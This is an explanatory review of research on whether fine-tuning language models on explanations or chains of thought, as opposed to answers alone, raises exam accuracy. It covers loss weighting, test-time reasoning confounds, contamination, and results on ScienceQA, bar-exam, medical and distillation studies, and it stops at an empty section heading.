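# Whether training on answer explanations improves language models' exam accuracy beyond training on answers alone

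## What does it mean to train on answers or on explanations?

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It answers an exam question by continuing the question's text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To improve exam scores, they use questions with known answers and choose what text should follow each question. That text can be the correct answer alone, or it can include an explanation, which gives the reasons or steps for the answer. Papers often call an explanation a rationale or a chain of thought. A reasoning trace, the long working-out that a reasoning model writes before its answer, also counts as an explanation.

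Explanations take effort to obtain and computing power to train on, so it matters whether they improve accuracy on new exam questions. The older exams are mostly no longer useful tests for the strongest models of December 2026. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark (a standard test for models) saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score observed. They found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its main index in September because models had saturated it. Its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro and the mathematics tests AIME 2025 and MATH-500 among its legacy evaluations. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026)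 reports that AI has also reached the maximum score on an exam designed for people, the American law-school admission test.

The question now matters in practice for small and specialised models, such as the LLaMA and Gemma models that *Empowering Smaller Models* (2025) tuned with chains of thought for Ukrainian exam tasks. It also matters for interpreting the gains that developers report, since an exam score can rise for reasons that have little to do with explanations.

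### Three targets for one question

Take an invented question:

> A car covers 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1 hour. What is its average speed over the whole trip?
> (A) 75 km/h  (B) 80 km/h  (C) 82.5 km/h  (D) 90 km/h

The answer is B. Option C is there for anyone who averages the speeds of the two legs, 75 and 90.

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to a target text after the question. Write *x* for the question and *y* for the target, a string of *n* tokens. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For one example it is

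$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens before position *t*. The loss would be zero if the model gave every target token a probability of 1. During training the earlier tokens always come from the correct target. In an exam they come from the model itself, mistakes included.

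Now split the target into an answer *a* and an explanation *r*. Three arrangements cover most of the research.

| Training | Target text | Loss for one question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | B | $-\log p(a \mid x)$ |
| Explanation-first | The trip is 150 + 90 = 240 km long and takes 2 + 1 = 3 hours. 240 ÷ 3 = 80. B | $-\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r)$ |
| Answer-first | B. The trip is 150 + 90 = 240 km long and takes 2 + 1 = 3 hours. 240 ÷ 3 = 80. | $-\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, a)$ |

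In answer-first training, the model learns to write its answer letter before the explanation, and the loss is the answer-only loss plus a term for the explanation. Because the model chooses the letter before it writes any explanation, training on explanations can improve that choice only indirectly, by changing parameters that both terms share.

Explanation-first training has no term for $p(a \mid x)$. It teaches the model to read the letter off a finished explanation, which is nearly trivial once that explanation has reached 80. The hard part is writing the explanation, which falls under $p(r \mid x)$. In the exam, the model has to write its own explanation. If it writes that the average of 75 and 90 is 82.5, a last step consistent with that gives C.

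In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small models on all three targets and found that the order of answer and explanation affected accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two of the targets by training one copy of a model to produce the explanation followed by the answer and another to produce the answer alone. This is a matched comparison, in which the model, questions and training settings are the same and only the target text differs.

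### What else changes with the target

Even a matched comparison can change four things at once, and a difference in score does not reveal which of them did the work.

The most obvious difference between an answer and an explanation is the content. In a four-option question, the correct letter carries at most two bits of information. The explanation of the car question contains a rule, total distance over total time, that applies to any trip. An explanation in a medical exam might instead contain a fact about a drug, and a model could benefit from that fact without learning anything about reasoning.

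Adding explanations also increases the number of training tokens. If each explanation is 40 tokens long and each answer is one, a thousand questions supply 41,000 target tokens instead of 1,000, and the model does correspondingly more computation. To control for this, Zhu and colleagues replaced each explanation with a blank sequence of equal length, which keeps the extra tokens and computation but removes the meaning.

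The third change is that the answer carries less weight in the loss. The standard loss counts every token equally. *VCORE* (2025) writes it as an average over the target's tokens, $-\log p(y \mid x)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the target's length. In answer-only training, the letter B has all of the weight. With a 40-token explanation before or after it, its weight falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%, and with a 4,000-token reasoning trace it falls to about 0.025%. Yet only the letter counts toward the exam score. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) describes a wrong answer as "drowned out" by the loss on the reasoning. Weight doesn't exactly measure influence, however, because tokens that the model already predicts well add little to the loss, however many there are.

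Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried to restore the balance with a second round of training. In that round the explanation stays in view, but only the answer tokens count:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(a \mid x, r)$$

This resembles answer-only training, but the model still reads *r* before it predicts *a*. Across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the second round raised a composite score that is 70% accuracy and 30% correct formatting. On the largest model, the score rose from 0.802 to 0.844, with the same markers around reasoning and answer in both cases. The second round also adds more training, so the new weighting may not explain all of the gain.

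The last change comes at test time. A model trained explanation-first writes out its reasoning before giving its answer. A model trained only on answers is usually tested by having it answer directly, without writing any reasoning first. A model trained answer-first can be tested the same way because, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, the answer comes before the explanation, so the model need not go on to write one. Written reasoning is extra computation that later tokens can build on. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* cites theoretical work showing that it lets a transformer, the standard design of language model, solve problems it could not otherwise solve with the same fixed number of layers. A model that reasons before answering might therefore score higher because of the extra computation, regardless of what it learned from the training explanations.

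### Separating the training from the test

Two choices are in play, one about training and one about testing, and they make a table of four cells.

| | Tested by direct answering | Tested with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without explanations | The usual test of answer-only training | A prompt asks for reasoning that the fine-tuning never showed |
| Trained with explanations | Answer-first training, or explanation-first training with the reasoning suppressed | The usual test of explanation-first training |

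Many comparisons run along the diagonal, from the top left cell to the bottom right, and so change both choices together. Let *S* be accuracy, with a first subscript for training (A for answers only, E for explanations) and a second for the test (D for direct, W for written reasoning). The diagonal difference then splits into two parts:

$$S_{EW} - S_{AD} = (S_{ED} - S_{AD}) + (S_{EW} - S_{ED})$$

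The first bracket is the effect of training on explanations when the model must answer directly. The second is the change in the explanation-trained model's score when it may write before answering. Suppose a model trained only on answers scores 60% when answering directly, while a model trained on explanations scores 62% answering directly and 70% when it may write first. A paper that reports only the diagonal cells, 60% and 70%, would show a gain of ten points, but the gain is only two points when both models answer directly. The top right cell gives the answer-only model's score when it is prompted to reason. If that score were also 70%, training on explanations would have added nothing on a test with written reasoning.

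In the bottom left cell, "without reasoning" can mean several things. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, then tested them with the reasoning field left empty. They describe what the models do in this test as implicit reasoning. But the 8-billion-parameter model still produced 241 tokens per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 7,961 on the competition problems of AIME 2024. A bare answer to either takes only a handful of tokens. Much of the working may have moved from the reasoning field into the visible response, which would place these results nearer the right-hand column. Counting output tokens is a quick way to check whether a model is answering directly.

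### What counts as a new question

Exam accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model answers new questions if the model saw the exam's questions in training. Item contamination occurs when training data contains test questions, or text close enough to reveal their answers. Task familiarity is improvement from practising an exam's format and question types without having seen the test questions.

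*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) divides contaminating text into exact duplicates, which contain a test question word for word apart from formatting, and semantic duplicates, which share so much of its logic that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A question about a cyclist who rides 30 km in two hours and then 18 km in one would arguably be a semantic duplicate of the car question, though a schoolteacher would call it practice. Contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary preparation here, and an explanation can introduce test material even when the training question looks harmless.

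Task familiarity can distort comparisons between models, even though it isn't cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this preparation training on the test task and say it "is not a malpractice". On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, newer models appeared to get more accuracy out of the same amount of computing. After the researchers adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same curve. Answer-only training, like training on explanations, gives a model practice with the format, so it is a fairer baseline for explanations than the untrained model.

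### Who writes the explanations

People can write explanations, as textbook authors and tutors do. Zhu and colleagues wanted 20,000 examples for each of their datasets and judged that paying people to write that many would cost too much. Like many researchers, they used a stronger model, called the teacher, to write training text for a weaker one, called the student.

One way to use a teacher is to give it each question with the correct answer and ask for a justification, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with Mistral-7B-Instruct. This yields an explanation for every question, including those the teacher could not have solved. But the teacher is fitting its explanation to an answer it was given. If told that the answer to the car question is C, it might well write a fluent argument for averaging the two speeds.

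Zhu and colleagues instead hid the answer from GPT-3.5, let it attempt each question up to ten times, and kept only explanations that ended in the correct answer. This filter checks the final answer but not the reasoning. On a four-option question, a teacher that guessed at random would pick the correct answer at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time. Filtering also removes the questions the teacher never answers correctly, which are likely to be the hardest, so a matched comparison has to drop the same questions from the answer-only arm.

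The student model can also write its own explanations. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* summarises an early method, STaR, in which a model produces explanations, trains on those that led to correct answers, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Yu and colleagues describe later variants in which the model keeps its correct attempts and rewrites others using the reference answer as a guide. No stronger model is involved, so any improvement has to come from the answer key and the student's existing knowledge.

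## Do explanations written by people raise exam scores?

Training on explanations written by people has sometimes raised models' accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In matched comparisons, the effect has ranged from a gain of about four points to a loss of about twelve. That loss and one of the gains come from the same set of school science questions.

### Early experiments

Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five options and a written solution. They started with 34,202 problems of the kind found in the GMAT and GRE, two admission tests for graduate study, and had crowdworkers write about 70,000 more modelled on them. Some workers changed little more than the numbers, so to guard against item contamination, the researchers looked up the closest training problems for each held-out problem and removed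 the copies by hand.

Ling and colleagues' network wrote a solution and then the letter of its answer, which makes this explanation-first training. While writing, it could use arithmetic operations such as division and store the results for later steps. It answered 36.4% of the 250 test questions correctly, where guessing gives 20%, and most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations. Three networks trained on the written solutions but without the arithmetic operations scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about what guessing gives. Ling and colleagues report that their method failed without the solutions, because too many possible programs lead from a question to its answer. But they give no score for an answer-only model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

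*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared training with and without human-written explanations on a task simpler than an exam. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowdworkers explained the correct label for each pair in an existing dataset of about 570,000 pairs. A network trained on labels alone averaged 84.01% accuracy over five training runs. With an added component that explained the label after the network had chosen it, the average was 83.96%. The standard deviation was about 0.25 points in both cases, so even a one-point gain would have been visible.

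The low weight of the answer in the loss, described in the previous section, probably does not explain this null result, because Camburu and colleagues weighted the label and the explanation separately and chose the weights that worked best on validation data.

Accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7% when the explanation came first. In this version, one network wrote an explanation, and another chose the label from it without seeing the two sentences. The second network chose correctly 96.83% of the time when it was given explanations written by people. Most of the errors therefore arose when the first network wrote the explanation, which is the term $p(r \mid x)$ in the earlier notation.

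Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, used everyday questions such as what people do in their time off. They put the explanations in the model's input, beside the question, rather than in the target text. They tuned BERT, an early language model, to pick one of three options. It scored 63.8% without explanations and 65.5% when human explanations accompanied the training questions but not the test questions, a gain of about 16 correct answers on 950 questions.

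The score rose to 72.6% when a second model wrote explanations for both the training and the test questions. That larger gain disappeared when the exam changed to five options per question. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports scores on the newer version of 56.7% for plain BERT, 58.2% with human explanations in training and 55.7% with the generated ones.

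When Rajani and colleagues showed BERT the human explanations at test time as well, it scored 89.8% on the three-option version. They call this comparison unfair because the people who wrote the explanations had seen the correct answers, and 58% of the explanations contained the answer. The score therefore measures how much the explanations give away, and is weak evidence of how much a model can learn from explanations and apply to questions that come without them.

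Some human explanations also mislead models. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied a different kind of explanation, in which people mark the parts of a text that justify an answer. They described accuracy gains from training on these explanations as "elusive". On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model scored 74% when it saw only the marked passages and 68% when it saw the full text. But the marked passages led it to a wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions, and it would have got 27% of those right from the full text. Training methods that accounted for differences in how useful the marked passages were improved accuracy by about 3% on MultiRC and by 0.4% on another dataset, e-SNLI.

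### A gain on school science questions

Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, used school questions instead of crowdsourced puzzles. Their dataset, ScienceQA, has 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school curricula in natural science, social science and language. Most questions have their own explanation, averaging 48 words. Most also have a lecture, about 125 words of general background for a whole class of questions. The researchers randomly split the questions into 12,726 for training, 4,241 for validation and 4,241 for testing.

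Lu and colleagues fine-tuned UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with about 0.2 billion parameters, on three targets. The model scored 70.12% when trained on answers alone, 73.33% when trained on the answer followed by the explanation, and 74.11% when a lecture was added between the two. The 3.99-point gain from the first target to the third is about 169 test questions, too many to attribute to chance in which questions were chosen. However, the paper gives only one score for each target, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

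In both explanation arms, the model answers before it writes the explanation, so the gain cannot come from the extra computation of writing out reasoning first. The gain is an estimate of $S_{ED} - S_{AD}$ in the earlier formula.

Accuracy rose by 6.9 points in social science, 4.0 in language and 2.8 in natural science. It rose by 5.2 points on questions with a picture, even though UnifiedQA received only a short caption produced by another program in place of the picture. The model may simply have learned facts and patterns that recur across the course. If the explanations had mainly taught it to reason in steps, one might expect the largest gain in natural science.

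The dataset has 261 different lectures for 17,798 questions, or about 68 questions per lecture, so a lecture attached to a test question had almost certainly appeared in training too. This overlap is legitimate, since textbooks also use one lesson for many questions. But the dataset also has only 9,122 different questions among its 21,208 examples. The rest repeat a question's wording, perhaps with another picture or other options, and a random split will put many of these repeats in both the training and test sets. The answer-only model was trained on the same repeats, so they cannot explain the gain by themselves, but they make it harder to tell how far the gain would carry over to questions from another publisher.

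Lu and colleagues also report that training with explanations requires fewer questions. UnifiedQA trained with lectures and explanations on 40% of the questions, about 5,100, matched the answer-only model trained on all 12,726. But the smaller training set still contained over ten times as many words of target text, because an answer option averages about four words, while a lecture and an explanation together run to more than 170. Training with explanations could be worthwhile for a school or a testing company that already has them, but someone who had to pay people to write them might do better to buy more questions.

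### A loss on the same questions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with FLAN-Alpaca, another model of about 0.2 billion parameters, and got the opposite result.

| Training on ScienceQA, text only | UnifiedQA (Lu and colleagues) | FLAN-Alpaca (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 70.12% | 81.63% |
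| Answer-first | 73.33%, or 74.11% with lecture | 69.68% |
| Explanation-first | not tested | 69.32% |

Writing a long explanation first may lower a model's score because the model can stop or run out of room before it reaches the answer. Lu and colleagues offered this as the main reason for a drop they saw in GPT-3, a much larger model that they prompted with examples but did not train. On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3 scored 73.6% when it gave the answer first, and between 51.5% and 60.6% when it gave a lecture or explanation first. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in their own model and found that its outputs never reached 400 tokens, under a limit of 512, so truncation does not explain that model's loss.

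To examine the explanations themselves, they then split the task between two separately trained models, one that wrote the explanation and one that read it and chose the answer. The generated explanations were close to the reference text, scoring 90.73 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences. But accuracy was only 78.57%, about three points lower than with answer-only training.

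The researchers read 50 of the wrong answers and found invented facts in 28 of the explanations (56%). One question asked whether two magnets would attract or repel each other, and its picture showed a north pole facing a south pole. The model, which could not see the picture, wrote that two south poles were facing each other, correctly stated that like poles repel, and gave the wrong answer. An explanation can therefore overlap almost entirely with the reference and still be useless, because most of its words are standard phrasing that the model has learned well, while the answer depends on the one or two words it had to guess.

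Invented facts convincingly explain those particular errors, but they cannot explain most of the loss. In answer-first training, a false statement comes after the answer and so cannot affect it, yet the answer-first model lost 11.95 points, almost as much as the explanation-first model. When Zhang and colleagues split the explanation-first task between two models, accuracy rose from 69.32% to 78.57%, although the explanations still contained invented facts. The split alone recovered about nine of the twelve lost points, which suggests that the loss came mostly from making one small model learn a long explanation and a short answer together.

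The low weight of the answer in the loss could explain FLAN-Alpaca's result, but it would also apply to UnifiedQA, which gained. The answer format may account for the difference. UnifiedQA learned to write out the text of the chosen option, and Lu and colleagues then matched its output to the most similar option, whereas FLAN-Alpaca's outputs name the option by its letter. An answer of several words has more weight in the loss than a single letter, and matching by similarity can still pick the intended option when the output contains small errors. Nobody has tested whether these differences are enough to reverse the result.

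The conflict comes more from the answer-only scores, which are 11.5 points apart, than from the best answer-first scores, which are 4.4 points apart. The choice of model may explain some of the 11.5-point gap, but probably not all of it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced FLAN-Alpaca with UnifiedQA in the final version of their system, accuracy fell only from 85.31% to 82.55%. The training procedure may explain much of the rest. If so, the UnifiedQA baseline was weak, and explanations helped it partly by making up for answer-only training that could have gone better. Training both models with both procedures on all three targets would settle the question and take little compute.

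The result changed again when Zhang and colleagues gave the models features extracted from the pictures themselves. This eliminated 17 of the 28 invented-fact errors. The two-model system now scored 85.31%, compared with 82.62% for a model that answered directly using the same picture features. With larger models of about 0.7 billion parameters, the scores were 90.45% and 84.56%. Captions had raised the two-model system's score by only 0.8 points.

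So a written explanation can help when the model has the information it needs to write a true one. However, the system with explanations also uses two models instead of one and writes out its reasoning during the test. The comparison therefore supports using explanations to work out answers, but it does not show that training on them improves a model's direct answers.

### The bar exam

In most US states, lawyers must pass a bar exam to practise. The exam includes 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and preparation books explain the answers to practice questions at length. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 1,514 such practice questions with their explanations. They tested the models on a separate set of 200 questions and report no overlap between the two sets.

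The original explanations were informal and often brief. The researchers made a second version of the training data, using a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, to rearrange each explanation into the structure law students learn: issue, rule, application to the facts and conclusion. They also varied the order of answer and explanation, the layout of the response and whether the prompt included a worked example, testing 24 combinations in all.

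Averaged over these setups, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 35.8% without training to 52.5% after training on 20 questions from each of seven areas of law. Llama 2 rose from 18.5% to 36.8%, but needed up to 225 questions per area. These gains are large for so little data, but Fernandes and colleagues counted a response as wrong whenever their program could not find an answer letter in it, which happened often before training. Some untrained models repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit, so in the explanation-first setups they never chose an option.

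Dividing the mean accuracy by the share of readable responses gives a rough estimate of how accurate the models were when they gave an answer.

| Model | Training questions per area | Mean accuracy | Unreadable responses | Accuracy among readable responses (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0 | 35.8% | 30.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 46.1% | 12.5% | 53% |
| Llama 3 | 20 | 52.5% | 1.6% | 53% |
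| Llama 3 | up to 225 | 51.6% | 0.7% | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 18.5% | 42.7% | 32% |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 21.9% | 31.0% | 32% |
| Llama 2 | 20 | 34.1% | 2.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | up to 225 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 39% |

For Llama 3, nearly all of the improvement came from producing a readable answer. Training on just seven questions, one from each area, raised its score by ten points, and seven questions are too few to teach much law. The best scores also suggest that training added little legal knowledge. The best untrained run of Llama 3 reached 62%, and the best trained run reached 67%, close to the average of 67.5% for people who take the exam. These two runs were the highest of many, so they overstate typical performance. Averaged over repeated runs, the best untrained setup scored 56.9% and the best trained setup 59.0%, a difference of about four questions out of 200.

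Llama 2 seems to have learned something more. Its accuracy among readable responses rose by about six points, and the accuracy of its best averaged setup rose from 33.8% to 45.1%. But the untrained model chose option C too often, and this bias faded with training. Training on any balanced set of questions might have corrected it.

Restructuring the explanations had no clear effect on accuracy. Llama 3's scores followed the amount of training data more closely with the restructured explanations (R² of 0.839) than with the originals (0.248). R² measures how well a curve fits the scores, so a high R² does not imply high accuracy. The restructured version appeared in 16 of Llama 3's 21 top-ranked setups, three for each amount of training data, but in only 11 of Llama 2's 21. The restructured explanations were also no longer purely human-written. In one example, the larger model added the name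 of a constitutional doctrine that was not in the original, and Fernandes and colleagues did not check the rewritten texts for accuracy.

The same rankings offer weak evidence about whether the explanation should come before or after the answer. For Llama 3, the explanation came first in 13 of the 21 top setups, but three of those 13 were untrained. Among the trained setups, the explanation came first in 10 and the answer in 8. Llama 2 did better with the answer first, as in all nine of its top setups with 75 or more training questions per area. Llama 2, the weaker model, may have gained little from its own explanations because they were often wrong, as with the small models on ScienceQA. Counts of top-ranked setups are a crude measure, though, and the researchers did not report the average difference between the two orders.

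Every setup trained the model on text that included an explanation, so the experiment can compare kinds of explanation and their position but cannot measure how much explanations add beyond answers alone. Training on answers alone would also have taught the models to give one clear letter and stop. Judging by the table, it could have produced most of Llama 3's gain.

### Medical question banks

Medicine looks like a good subject for a better test, since its exams depend on a large body of facts and experts have already explained many of the questions. *MedMCQA* (2022) draws on entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India and covers 21 subjects. It splits training and test questions by exam to keep similar questions from appearing in both sets. However, *MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly half of MedMCQA's evaluation questions have no explanation and that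 some explanations are duplicates. It also points out that the original MedMCQA paper reports only accuracy and does not use the explanations.

Kim and colleagues built their own bank of 965 questions from five smaller specialties, such as speech and language pathology, and supplied two explanations for each question. They use these explanations to grade the ones that models write. They reserved 940 questions for testing and the other 25 for worked examples, leaving none for training. Neither paper contains a matched comparison between training on answers alone and training on the explanations.

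*MedExpQA* (2024) also includes explanations written by doctors, but gives them to the model as reference material for answering the question. One version contains the full explanation, another contains only the part about the wrong options, and a third hides direct references to the options. *MedExpQA* treats the results as an upper bound on how well a model can do when given expert knowledge. As with the common-sense questions, these scores do not measure what a model would retain from training.

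A smaller Chinese dataset comes closer to a proper test. Li and colleagues took five-option questions, mainly from medical qualification exams, and asked medical experts to explain the correct answers. They used 2,172 questions for training and 242 for testing. Their system combined a classifier that chose an option with a generator that learned to write the expert's explanation. During training, an extra term in the loss encouraged the two to agree on an answer, so that the classifier could benefit from what the generator learned. In the test, the classifier answered directly, without reading any explanation.

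The classifier scored 62.81% with this help and 58.68% without it. Both versions could consult passages retrieved from medical books and databases. The 4.13-point gain is almost the same size as the one on ScienceQA, but on a test of 242 questions it means 152 correct answers instead of 142. Li and colleagues say their improvements are not statistically significant, and the test is too small to confirm such a gain.

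The researchers also had 17,629 more questions with answers but no explanations. Adding these to the training data raised the classifier's score from 58.68% to 69.01% without the experts' explanations. Adding the explanations as well raised it to 70.66%, a gain of four correct answers, compared with ten before the extra questions were added.

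## Do explanations written by a stronger model raise exam scores?

In 2022 and 2023, several groups used large models to write explanations for training smaller "student" models. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, had a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model reason step by step, kept the explanations that ended in the correct answer, and fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on them. With a 6.7-billion-parameter student, explanation-first training beat answer-only training on seven of twelve tasks. It raised accuracy from 15.0% to 33.3% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but lowered it from 76.2% to 56.8% on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, raised another student's score on GSM8K from 8.11% to 21.99%. Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic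 Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, found that one explanation per question lowered a small student's accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 60.2% to 50.0%, while up to 30 per question raised it to 67.0%. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained the answer and the explanation as separate tasks, so the student could still answer directly. On e-SNLI, where human explanations had made no difference to Camburu and colleagues' network, this method beat answer-only training on the full dataset while using only 12.5% of the data.

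Some of these comparisons also changed the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues' filter removed questions only from the training set with explanations, and the student model that improved on OpenBookQA saw far more examples than the one trained on answers alone. Later studies matched the two training sets more closely and covered more kinds of questions.

### One student on eighteen datasets

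Zhu and colleagues ran their matched comparison of answer-only and explanation-first training on 18 datasets. The student was LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was GPT-3.5. The datasets include arithmetic problems and school science exams, but also simpler classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets when the training text included explanations. It rose by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, and by smaller amounts on both parts of ARC, a collection of school science exam questions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, but by only 0.2 points on CR, a set of customer reviews. A drop of 0.2 points could easily be chance, so explanations may have made no real difference on CR.

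These scores compare the diagonal cells of the earlier table, so part of each change may come from writing out reasoning during the test. The arithmetic gains may also come partly from repetition. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training questions, so Zhu and colleagues had to go through them several times to collect 20,000 explanations. The model trained on explanations would then have seen several different explanations of the same question, while the model trained on answers alone would have seen the same number repeatedly. Varied explanations can help a lot. When Ho and colleagues gave their student up to 64 explanations per question, its score on MultiArith rose from 33.3% to 53.3%.

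To find out why explanations lowered some scores, Zhu and colleagues read 100 wrong responses from the explanation-trained student to questions that the answer-only student got right. The explanation was illogical in 57 responses, missed the point in 18 and mostly restated the question in 23. The answer failed to follow from the explanation in only two. As on e-SNLI, most of the errors arose in writing the explanation.

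The blank sequences described earlier support this reading. When Zhu and colleagues tried them on three datasets, including QQP, accuracy returned to about the answer-only level, so the extra length and computation did not cause the drops in accuracy. But a model soon learns to predict a fixed blank sequence perfectly, after which the sequence adds almost nothing to the training loss. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that learning a long and varied text competes with learning the answer.

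Zhu and colleagues still found both gains and losses when they changed the experiment. On six of the datasets, they tried three other student models, including LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen-7B, and explanations still lowered some scores. Explanations from two stronger teachers, LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, also gave mixed results. Searching for the best learning rate and number of training passes reduced the drop on QQP from 9.2 to 4.7 points, while the gain on GSM8K stayed at 50.9 points.

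The same kind of loss can occur with newer models and teachers. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on judging how relevant a document is to a search query, rather than on exams. At every model size, models trained without reasoning text scored 1 to 4 points higher than those trained with it. Replacing explanations from DeepSeek-R1 with more thorough ones from Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The 14-billion-parameter student's ranking score on one test fell from 66.8 to 65.7.

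The effect also depends on the student model. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), which uses questions about industrial equipment, removing the explanations from the training text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.2%, while Ministral-8B improved slightly. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which models fine-tuned without explanations did much worse on reasoning tasks. That agrees with the arithmetic half of Zhu and colleagues' results, but a survey limited to reasoning tasks would not cover the other half.

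### Difficult tasks and difficult questions

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty: the harder the task, the more explanations help. One of their measures of difficulty is the accuracy of the answer-only student, and its correlation with the gain has a strength of 0.93, where 1 would mean that all the datasets lay on a straight line. The equation they print for that line, however, has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs. As printed, it predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every dataset, which contradicts the 11 losses. The matching graph has its accuracy axis reversed, which probably explains the slip. In the notation used earlier, with scores as fractions, the corrected line is

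$$S_{EW} - S_{AD} = 0.6730 - 0.8031\,S_{AD}$$

The line predicts that explanations add 51 points when answer-only training gives 20%, add 19 points when it gives 60%, and subtract 5 points when it gives 90%. The predicted gain is zero at about 84%.

Part of this relationship is built into the calculation. Answer-only accuracy appears on both sides of the equation, and a student that already scores 90% cannot gain more than ten points. Moving $S_{AD}$ to the right-hand side gives

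$$S_{EW} = 0.6730 + 0.1969\,S_{AD}$$

so the explanation-trained student should score between about 71% and 85% whether the answer-only student scores 20% or 90%. The four arithmetic datasets also have a strong pull on the line, because their gains are so much larger than the rest. With so few datasets, it is hard to separate tasks that are difficult from tasks that need calculation.

Zhu and colleagues' second measure avoids the first of these problems. They used the length of the explanations that LLaMA-2 writes before any fine-tuning as a sign of difficulty, and found that it had a correlation of 0.71 with the gain. The correlation disappeared when they used the length of GPT-3.5's explanations instead. They suspect that GPT-3.5 had been trained on similar questions, which would distort the length of its explanations. The two parts of ARC are simpler to compare because both contain school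 science questions, and the gain was larger on the harder part.

The hardest questions on an exam are not necessarily the ones that benefit from training on explanations. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations by DeepSeek-V3.2 for 10,178 questions from MedQA, which follows the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy on 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. When Qwen3-8B was scored on its most common answer across 64 attempts at each question, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. They then sorted the questions by how often Qwen3-8B had answered correctly before this training.

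| Correct option before training | Questions | Became correct | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 951 | 0 | 40 |
| Second most common | 196 | 123 | 0 |
| Third | 56 | 21 | 0 |
| Fourth | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Never given | 48 | 7 | 0 |

After training, the student correctly answered 63% of the questions where the correct option had been its second choice, but only 15% of those where it had never given that option. Training mostly helped it choose between answers it already sometimes gave. In this experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared the student before and after training but did not train another on answers alone, so some of the improvement could be due to familiarity with the task.

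The improvement also did not extend to MedMCQA, the Indian medical exam, where accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.4%. A weaker student, Mistral-7B, gained far more on MedQA, going from 48.6% to 67.6%. The stronger student's written reasoning got worse as its answers improved. Another model, acting as judge, found factual errors in 50.3% of the student's reasoning steps, up from 30.6%.

### Larger students and longer explanations

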